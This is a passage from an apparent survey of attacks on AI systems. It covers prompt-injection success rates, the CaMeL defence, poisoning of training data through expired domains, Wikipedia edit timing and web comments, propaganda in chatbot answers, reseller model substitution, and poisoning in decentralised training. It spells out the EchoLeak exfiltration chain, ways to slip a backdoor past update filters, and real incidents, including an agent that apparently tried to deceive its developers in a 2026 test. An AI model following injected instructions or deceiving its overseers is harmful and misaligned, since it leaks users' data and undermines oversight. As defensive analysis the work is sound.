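| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

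The formula overestimates the risk, especially after many attempts, but the risk still rises a lot as attempts increase. Extra safeguards lowered the risk for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts, but only to 57.1%. In the same system card, 200 attempts against a restricted coding agent all failed, so the risk depends heavily on what the agent does.

Whether attempts succeed independently doesn't matter to an attacker who sends one message to many people and doesn't care who falls for it. At a 1% success rate, 1,000 inboxes yield ten leaks on average. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1%, the attacker would need 10,000 inboxes for the same result, which may cost little more. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts are easier to detect. These obstacles make an attack harder but don't put a fixed limit on the damage.

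### Separating instructions from data

Training and filtering lower the rate at which attacks succeed. A different approach is to build the system so that text from strangers can't choose its actions, even if it completely fools a model. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which several of the researchers behind *The Attacker Moves Second* helped to create. It wasn't among the 12 defences they broke. As *Trident* (2026) describes it, CaMeL divides the work between two models and a set of rules. For the doctor's request, it would work like this:

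1. A planning model sees only the request. It writes a short program that fetches the new messages, has them summarised and shows her the result.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks every action against the rules.

The stranger's line reaches only the quarantined model. It can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that forwards messages, because the planning model finished the program before the system opened the mail. FIDES, a related design, labels each piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and hides untrusted values from the planning model.

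The guarantee covers the system's actions but not the truth of what it writes. If the stranger falsely writes that a patient has cancelled an operation, the summary may repeat the claim, just as an assistant that searches the web may repeat propaganda. The guarantee also holds only if the rules are correct and the software enforces them without mistakes.

Rules strict enough to prevent leaks also block legitimate work. Suppose the doctor asks the assistant to send a report to the address a patient gave in an email. A strict rule blocks the message because the address came from untrusted content. The system could ask the doctor for approval instead, but this prevents leaks only if she checks the address.

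Measurements of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a competing design, found that no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 30% of ordinary tasks. In 2025, CaMeL's developers had reported 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Differences in the rules may explain part of the gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) cites a test on 21 workplace chat tasks in which a similar system, TypeGuard, completed 15 tasks with its rules switched off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

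CaMeL also requires more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. The increase can be much larger when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, largely because the planning model had to prepare for every screen the agent might encounter.

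A simpler option for a clinic that needs only summaries is to give the assistant no way to send anything. The stranger's instruction to forward messages then fails even if the model tries to follow it, but the doctor has to write her own replies.

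## Measurements of how hostile content reaches AI systems

Poisoning and prompt injection require an attacker to get hostile content to the model. Researchers have measured how hard that is for models that train on web pages and for assistants that search the web while answering a question.

### Lists of web addresses

The makers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user then downloads the images from those addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe an attack on such lists that they call split-view poisoning. It relies on the fact that someone who downloads from an address a year after the list was compiled may get a different image from the one the makers saw.

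When owners stop paying for a domain name, it expires and anyone can buy it. An attacker who buys one can put any image at its old addresses without having to break into a website. The captions stay the same, so the attacker looks for addresses whose captions suit the attack.

Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had expired in 2022 and what it would cost to buy them. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have given an attacker control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two sets of captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. In a training test, 1,000 images were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

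Old lists are dangerous only if people still use them. To check whether people do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, namely domains that had changed hands and now served different images. One domain in CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, matched, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. A check of a few thousand LAION-400M domains found nothing malicious, though it compared images by overall similarity and so could have missed very small changes.

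The defence is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, with each address. Changing one pixel changes the hash, and making a different file with the same hash is infeasible. The downloader discards any image whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the paper first appeared, had no hashes.

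Checking hashes also throws away a lot of good data, which gives developers a reason to leave the check off. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, so most of the other 1.8 million were probably harmless. A looser fingerprint would accept resized images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to match it.

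### Editing just before the snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots of the site. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker edits an article just before a snapshot, so the snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site.

When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia, it made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copied the articles in a fixed order and published its progress, so they could usually predict when it would copy a given article to within about 30 minutes. Since about 32% of reversions took more than an hour, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in a snapshot. Of 35 editions in other languages, 22 were easier to poison, with rates of up to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so their timing is easier to predict.

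The researchers based these estimates on records of past edits and didn't edit any articles themselves. They ignored editing limits and bans, which would stop an attacker long before 6.5% of the encyclopedia had been altered. But an attacker who cares about only a few articles could try again at each snapshot.

Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. If volunteers catch vandalism in 2.5 hours on average, a randomly timed edit would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Neither change would keep out an edit that looks legitimate. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles in several languages cited the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin propaganda.

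### Comments as a route into training data

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set for language models. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues estimated whether an attacker could reach those pages by posting comments. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

1. **The page has comments.** The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%.
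2. **The comment survives text extraction.** Software strips menus and other clutter from each page, and 71.9% of the injected comments remained afterwards.
3. **The page survives filtering.** Rules on length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of pages. A language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder. Together, the filters passed about 5.5%.

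The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.0013, or 0.13%. Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed 250 documents, so an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000. Most of those pages have no comments, and an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments (250/(0.719 × 0.055)), which is easy to automate.

This assumes that the attacker can post on every page with comments. In Graf and colleagues' data, only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. An attacker who never registered would therefore have to try about 820,000 random pages. Some sites also block automated posting or delete spam, which can't be seen from a stored copy of a page.

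Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in stored pages with their own text, and tested automated posting only on private copies of the blogging software WordPress, not on real websites. They also used only the Dolma 3 filters. A company's private filters could let through much more or much less.

The two numbers in the calculation are also not directly comparable. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, much of it gibberish. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words. The comments were also fluent questions and answers, which may pass filters more easily than gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. In a test of this step, 65.3% of claims that one brand was better than another survived, but only 1.2% of gibberish attacks did. Comments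 may therefore work better for spreading opinions than for planting backdoors.

Graf and colleagues had a language model revise attackers' comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments weren't significantly more likely to get through. The filters evaluate whole pages, and a comment is usually a small part of a page.

Advertisements did not work as a route for hostile content. Common Crawl stores pages without running their scripts, so most of the million advertising slots that Graf and colleagues examined were empty, and none held a text advertisement. A crawler that ran the scripts did no better. It missed the text of most advertisements because they appeared in separate frames, and the little text it captured came from the advertising platforms, not the advertisers.

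### Hostile pages in search results

Many AI assistants search the web when asked a question and base their answers on what they find, a process called retrieval. A hostile page can influence these answers without being in the training data. Miller points out in *AI Manipulation* that the attack works on the live web without changing the model.

Hostile content can also reach AI systems quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video from October 2026, linked to a Russian group, that accused a US Senate candidate of misconduct. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation.

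A hostile page has to turn up in an assistant's search before it can affect the answer. In some experiments, prompt injection pushed a product to the top of a model's recommendations about 80% of the time. But Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Can It Reach the Generator?* that these experiments gave the hostile page directly to the model, bypassing the software that finds and ranks pages. Audits of working assistants include the search and ranking.

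*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers that Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews gave about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The share of answers citing sources that a hostile state owned or influenced was 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. During Sweden's election the same year, the share in Russian was 20.9%.

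The covert Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most of the others were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely told readers when a source was state-affiliated. The 34.6% therefore measures how often voters were pointed to such sources rather than how often the answers were false.

Citations of hostile sources didn't increase before the Latvian election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues infer that the differences between languages came mainly from how assistants choose sources, not from a coordinated campaign. The lack of an increase is good evidence against a campaign timed for the election, but a steady effort over many years wouldn't cause a sudden increase. The researchers also note that Russia has long tried to influence Russian speakers abroad, and that Latvia's Russian-language media made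 the effect stronger.

### Why the audits disagree

Other audits looked for false claims instead of hostile sources. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network, asking about each claim in an innocent, a leading and a malicious style. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of the 450 answers.

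For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers, only 5% of which supported the false claim. They criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation.

The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning the sanctions on the source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. The models included GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI said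 it had retired and offered only to developers.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found much higher rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. It deliberately chose data voids, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites cover but mainstream media barely mention.

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | An election, asked in Russian | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6% |
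| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims, in three styles | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, some broad and some obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Demos | 50 claims from one organisation | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI, Claude | Data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% |
| GDI, Claude | Data voids | Presenting the claim as true | 20% |
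| GDI, Mistral | Data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 71% |
| GDI, Mistral | Data voids | Presenting the claim as true | 34% |

The same answer can fail one audit and pass another. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude quoted the Russian Defense Ministry's claim and added that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI counted this answer as repeating the claim. An audit that counts citations of hostile sources would also count it, but an audit that counts support for falsehoods probably would not. Mistral answered the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the claim as fact.

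NewsGuard's own figures also depend on how it scores non-responses. According to the AI Incident Database, chatbots in the March audit repeated the claim in 33.55% of responses, gave no answer in 18.22% and debunked it in 48.22%. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the failure rate on Pravda claims was 24%, but that counts non-responses as failures. By the same measure, the March rate would have been 52%. The improvement may therefore be larger than a comparison of 33% with 24% suggests, unless the May questions were easier.

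The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sources. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, asked chatbots about the war in Ukraine. They cited such sources for almost a quarter of the questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views, compared with just over a tenth of the neutral ones. NPR asked chatbots 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods and judged that the chatbots "did surprisingly well" (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

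The auditors also disagree about the cause. Sadeghi and Blachez argue that the Pravda network floods the web to change what chatbots write, a tactic known as LLM grooming. There is some evidence that Russian operators want to do this. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes leaked plans for reference sites and fake think tanks meant to shape what AI systems treat as reliable. Evidence that the network has succeeded is weaker. According to UNITED24 Media, 56 of NewsGuard's 450 answers linked to Pravda articles. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of those had no such link. The false claims in those answers may have come from other sites, the training data or the question itself.

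Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids instead. The chatbots they tested cited Pravda sites in 34 answers to questions about obscure claims, and only four of those answers used the sites to support a falsehood. But data voids and deliberate manipulation can occur together, because a propagandist who invents a story also creates a topic that nobody else has covered. Data voids also don't explain the Latvian results, where hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Those sources were mostly open state media in Russian-language answers, whereas Alyukov and colleagues looked for a covert network in English-language ones.

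Blocking hostile sites may not stop their claims from spreading. In a small test with Claude, GDI excluded 191 sites from the search results. The number of answers for which such a site turned up fell from 30 of 34 to 1. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 of 34 answers when the sites were excluded and 13 of 34 when they were not, but the sample was too small to show a difference.

These audits measure how chatbots answer certain questions, but not how often people ask them. If one question in 1,000 concerned a data void and a third of the answers to those questions were false, about one answer in 3,000 would be false for this reason. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregate data on what users ask. But propagandists can also prompt people to ask about a false claim. More than 850,000 people saw the fake video about the Senate candidate in its first day, and some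 of them may well have asked a chatbot whether it was true.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that wants to feed AI models misleading or corrupted material until they become less useful. Artists have had more specialised tools since 2023. Glaze, from the University of Chicago, alters an image slightly so that a model trained on it learns the artist's style incorrectly. Nightshade, from the same group, alters images so that a model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs can produce cats when users ask for dogs. Its developers say they want to make training on unlicensed images so costly that companies prefer to buy licences.

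Technically, all these people are attackers, because they want a model to fail in a particular way and they control some of its training data. The theorems about poisoned records therefore apply to them as much as to propagandists. Hashes don't stop them, because they can publish the altered image from the start and never change it.

Calling them adversaries also suggests that they are doing something wrong, which is less clear. Trustworthiness, as ISO and IEC define it, depends on meeting stakeholders' expectations, and an artist whose pictures a company copies for training without permission is arguably a stakeholder. Glaze mainly protects the artist's own style, but Nightshade is harder to justify as self-defence because it can also spoil results for users who had no part in the copying. Corrupting text about medicine or public safety is harder still to justify, since people may rely on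 a model's answers and the poison could end up in any model, including one whose developers had respected artists' wishes.

A developer can avoid most of the artists' poison without detecting it, by leaving out work whose owners have refused permission. This wouldn't help against propagandists, who want AI companies to use their work.

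## Audits of model providers and of training runs open to anyone

A customer who buys access to a language model sends text to a seller's server and gets text back. The reply doesn't reveal which model wrote it, so a dishonest seller could answer with a cheaper model and keep the difference.

### Resellers of well-known models

OpenAI doesn't offer direct access in some countries, including China and Russia, and many researchers elsewhere find official prices too high. Unofficial resellers serve both groups. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for these resellers in the published code of papers from two large AI conferences. Of 92 projects that paid for access to a language model, 21 used at least one reseller. By searching GitHub for the resellers' addresses, the researchers found more projects and resellers, for a total of 17 resellers and 187 papers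 that used them. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four have since closed.

The researchers audited three popular resellers in late 2025, testing eight models at each. They identified the models by fingerprinting:

1. The auditor sends a fixed set of questions to many known models, choosing questions that different models answer differently.
2. A program turns each model's answers into a list of numbers, its fingerprint.
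3. The auditor sends the same questions to the reseller and computes a fingerprint from the replies.
4. The program finds the known model whose fingerprint is nearest.

In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the nearest fingerprint belonged to a different model from the one advertised. In three more, the advertised model's fingerprint was nearest but unusually far away.

| Model advertised | Nearest fingerprint | Cases |
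|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |

When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on servers they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest servers 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest sellers would produce about one false alarm, so most of the 11 mismatches probably reflect real differences.

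A mismatch still doesn't prove substitution. Hidden instructions that a reseller adds to each question could change how the genuine model answers. The program also always picks a model from its library, even if the real one isn't there. All three resellers sold "GPT-5", and two of their versions matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But on a hard mathematics contest, those two scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33% on that contest. GLM-4-9B therefore probably wasn't answering the mathematics questions, although the resellers may have switched models between tests.

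In four cases, the nearest model was larger or newer than the one advertised. A reseller has little obvious reason to supply GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5-mini. One reseller did have a motive for Gemini 2.0 Flash, because it charged about seven times the official price.

A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee good service either. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly. All three resellers' versions scored about 37%, even though their fingerprints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model but limited how long it could reason, to save money. Price had no clear relation to lost accuracy.

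Resellers can also distort research on attacks. Under one jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who tested the model through a reseller would have thought the official version safer than it was. The audit doesn't show how many of the 187 papers reported wrong results, and its findings on model identity cover only three of the 17 resellers.

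### Training a model with strangers

Some projects let strangers help train the model itself. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Volunteers and paid contributors could join without anyone's approval, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which made joining expensive. At least 70 participants contributed, and a blockchain network called Bittensor coordinated them.

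The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. Two models of similar size trained in conventional data centres, Llama 2 70B and K2, scored 65.6% and 65.5%. Covenant-72B did slightly worse than both on several other tests, but Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as much text. The comparison isn't fully controlled, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, but the results show that training open to strangers can produce a working model at this scale.

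In each round, participants trained on their own share of the data for 30 steps and uploaded a compressed update. A system called Gauntlet decided which updates to use:

1. A validator checks that every participant is active and has the current model.
2. It picks some of the participants, applies each one's update to the model and measures the loss on a small batch of text before and after. A useful update lowers the loss.
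3. It repeats this test on data assigned to that participant and on other data. A participant whose update helps more on the other data gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's work.
4. It keeps a ranking of participants from round to round, so that one lucky or unlucky batch has little effect.
5. It selects up to 20 updates and scales them relative to their median length before averaging. If the median length is 1, an update of length 100 shrinks to about 1.

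The scaling prevents the model replacement attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, because that attack needs one very large update. An attacker could still insert a backdoor gradually. For example, a participant could train on its assigned data plus a few documents that pair a rare trigger with a harmful command. Its update would still lower the loss on ordinary text, and the validator's test batches wouldn't contain the trigger, so its score would hardly change.

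Planting a backdoor would take few poisoned documents if Souly and colleagues' results hold for a model of this size. The 250 documents that sufficed in their experiments would be about 4% of the 5,760 passages a participant processed per round, and the attacker could spread them over many rounds. However, participants sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 entries in an update, which might weaken or delay a backdoor.

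On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and Gauntlet used the updates from 16.9 of them. Gauntlet deliberately kept more participants than it needed, and an update could also fail because of faulty equipment or a slow connection, so the difference isn't a count of attempted cheating.

### Splitting the model between participants

Covenant's participants needed such powerful machines because each held a copy of the whole model. In pipeline-parallel training, each machine holds only a few layers. It receives numbers called activations from the machine before it, runs them through its layers and passes the results on. Gradients then travel the other way. A cheating machine can corrupt everything that later machines compute from its output, and robust aggregators don't address this because they compare complete updates.

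Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used this method to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the training loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre.

The organiser, Pluralis Research, kept control of the most sensitive parts of the training run. It ran the first and last stages itself, and only its own machines averaged the parameters. A gatekeeper checked each newcomer's hardware, connection and software, then issued a short-lived signed credential. Pluralis could exclude a participant that cheated by refusing to renew its credential.

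These controls depend heavily on the software check. In the middle stages, outsiders owned most of the machines, and the averaging included parameters that they sent. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single dishonest participant can dictate an average, so a contributor that ran altered software could do serious damage. Software on a stranger's computer is also hard to verify, because the owner can change what the computer reports.

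Pluralis rejected 99.98% of about 3.3 million requests to join, but 89% of the rejections were because the run was full. Under 0.5% were for modified software, outdated software or unreachable machines, which are counted together. Avraham and colleagues report no attacks, but their data can't show whether anyone attempted one.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, presents a way to detect cheating during this kind of training by placing trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it, measures how far each worker's latest values are from that average, and flags a worker whose distance is unusually large or small. For example, suppose the median distance is 2 and the middle half of distances runs from 1.5 to 2.5, a spread of 1. The verifier multiplies the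 spread by a number, usually 1.5, and flags any distance at least that far from the median, which here means at least 3.5 or at most 0.5. A worker is normally banned after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one.

The table shows some of the results. Precision is the share of flagged workers that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious workers that the verifiers flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

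| Model and attack | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final loss | Loss without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, mixed attacks | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| 4 billion parameters, mixed attacks on activations | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% | 3.71 | 3.67 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, reversed gradients | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.89 | 3.82 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.99 | 3.82 |

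SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have ruined training, some of which pushed the loss above 10 when unchecked. It missed four gradient attacks completely. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little harm, and prove that the detection threshold limits the damage. But a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 16% less probability, which a developer would want to avoid.

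False alarms can also be a problem. In one test with 1.2 billion parameters, 62.5% of the workers that SENTINEL flagged were honest.

The theorem requires that fewer than half the workers at each stage are malicious. In the mixed-attack tests on the smallest model, the researchers put exactly three malicious workers among the eight at each stage. If the system placed the same number of attackers at random, each stage would have about a one-in-three chance of being at least half malicious, and at least one of the 16 stages would almost certainly violate the requirement.

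Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested attackers who tracked the running average themselves and tried to drift away from it slowly. SENTINEL caught them all, but the attack was severe enough to double the loss when no defence was used. A backdoor needs much smaller changes, and SENTINEL isn't designed to detect backdoors.

### Verifying the computation

A verifier can check whether a participant did the promised work instead of looking for suspicious results. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a method that combines hashes with occasional repetition. The table compares it with four others.

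| Method | What it proves | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the work | Two machines got the same result | Half of all computing power if every step is repeated | Machines can collude, and honest ones may round numbers differently |
| Hashing intermediate values | Nobody has changed the record since | Computing and storing the hashes | The record may have been false from the start |
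| Secure hardware | A genuine chip ran a particular program | Special chips, but no repeated work | The verifier has to trust the chip and its maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The stated computation produced the result | Up to a second per update for 10 million parameters | Too slow for large models |
| Training witness | The run very probably followed the declared steps | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory at 2 billion parameters | The practical version relies on tamper-resistant code on the trainer's machine |

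Zero-knowledge proofs give the strongest guarantee without requiring trust in a chip. If the time needed to generate a proof grew in proportion to a model's size, proving a single update to a model as large as Covenant-72B could take two hours, whereas Covenant's participants completed a training step in about 40 seconds.

Secure hardware is more practical for checking which model answers a customer. The chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement identifying that program. Zhang and colleagues recommend either using this method with openly released models or running those models oneself. But the signature can be trusted only while the chip's key stays secret, and in 2018 researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow.

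A training witness is a record of the whole training run, which the trainer produces as follows:

1. At every step, a recording program computes fingerprints of the model before and after the update, and hashes the training data used.
2. It adds them to a chain in which each entry depends on the previous one. Changing an old entry would therefore break the chain.
3. It replays randomly chosen steps and checks that they give the recorded results.
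4. Later, a verifier checks the chain and confirms that the finished model belongs to it. The verifier can also check whether a particular text was in the training data.

Hashing every parameter at every step would be slow, so the program first reduces each block of parameters to a few weighted sums. If two parameters are 3 and 5, and their fixed weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the sum is 5.8. Changing only one parameter changes the sum, so a cheat has to change both to keep it at 5.8, for instance to 7 and 2. With many parameters and many sums, an edit that leaves every sum the same has to alter a lot of parameters, which makes the edit easier to catch when the program replays the step.

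The chance of catching someone who tampers with training depends on how many steps they alter. If they secretly add one poisoned document in each of 250 steps and the program replays 1% of all steps, it misses every altered step about 8% of the time. Replaying 2% lowers that to 0.6%. Someone who puts all the poison into five steps would still escape 90% of the time at the 2% rate, although Souly and colleagues found that packing poison together makes it less effective.

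Liu and Sharma prove a limit on how often a cheat can succeed, assuming that the recording program is secure. Their practical version disguises the program's code to stop the trainer from altering it or copying its secret keys. The security assumption is significant because the trainer controls the machine and has plenty of time to study the code. A version with zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this assumption but run more slowly.

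Even a verified training run can produce a model with a backdoor. If the trainer includes poisoned documents in the declared training data, every replay will match. The trainer could also rig the random numbers used to set up the model, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction for simple networks, and a training witness would still certify the run. To prevent this rigging, the random numbers would have to come from a source the trainer can't control.

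## Reports of real incidents

Most incidents become known only because someone happened to notice them, although auditors do look for dishonest participants. The six cases below differ in who misbehaved and in how much harm anyone has confirmed.

| Case | Who misbehaved | Harm to real people or firms |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users | The chatbot posted abuse in public |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | The author of an email, played by researchers | None known |
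| postmark-mcp, 2025 | The supplier of a tool | Emails exposed to a stranger, number unknown |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | An outside contributor of code | None reported |
| Distillation, 2026 | Customers, according to the accusers | Alleged copying, loss unmeasured |
| AISI test, 2026 | The AI agent itself | Attempted deception of developers, no resulting harm found |

### Users who taught a chatbot to insult people

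On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to pick up the style of the people it talked to. Users sent it racist and sexist messages, and it soon began posting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline within a day and deleted the worst posts. The posts were public, so anyone could notice the harm as it happened, without special skill.

Two days later Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that the company's tests had missed. He didn't say what the vulnerability was. Tay would repeat any sentence if a user asked it to, and some of its most notorious posts were repetitions of this kind, which involved no learning. People often cite Tay as the first famous case of poisoning, but the public record doesn't show how much of its behaviour came from changes to the model and how much from repeating what users told it to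 say.

### An email that could empty a mailbox

In June 2025 the security firm Aim described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Aim's researchers showed that one email could make it leak data by prompt injection, without the victim clicking on anything:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. They read as if meant for a person and never mention an AI, so Microsoft's injection detector lets them through.
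2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot puts confidential text into the web address of an image. The link uses an unusual format that Copilot's filter didn't remove.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, by way of a Microsoft service it trusts, and so delivers the text to the attacker's server.

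Aim had told Microsoft in January, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the announcement. Microsoft said that no customer had been affected, but outsiders can't check this because only Microsoft has the logs. EchoLeak was demonstrated against a real product, but no theft using it is known.

### Tools with something extra inside

Agents often reach email and other services through small add-on programs written by third parties. One of these, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the Postmark service but was developed without Postmark's involvement. In September 2025, the security firm Koi found that the program's author had added a line to version 1.0.16 that put an outside address in the BCC field of every email the agent sent. Earlier versions had been harmless, so a user who inspected the program once and then accepted updates would have missed the change.

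Koi estimated that 300 organisations were exposing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in real use. Download counts include automated copying by mirrors and scanners, so the true figure could be far lower. The author withdrew the package after Koi made contact, but that didn't remove installed copies. Users had to delete the tool themselves and change any passwords they had sent by email.

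An attack on Amazon two months earlier could have harmed more people but apparently harmed no one. A hacker used a badly restricted access token to get a change into the public code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant with nearly a million installations. The change added instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. It got past every human check, and Amazon shipped it in an official release, then replaced the release after security researchers warned about it. According to Amazon, a syntax error had stopped the code from running.

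### The distillation accusations

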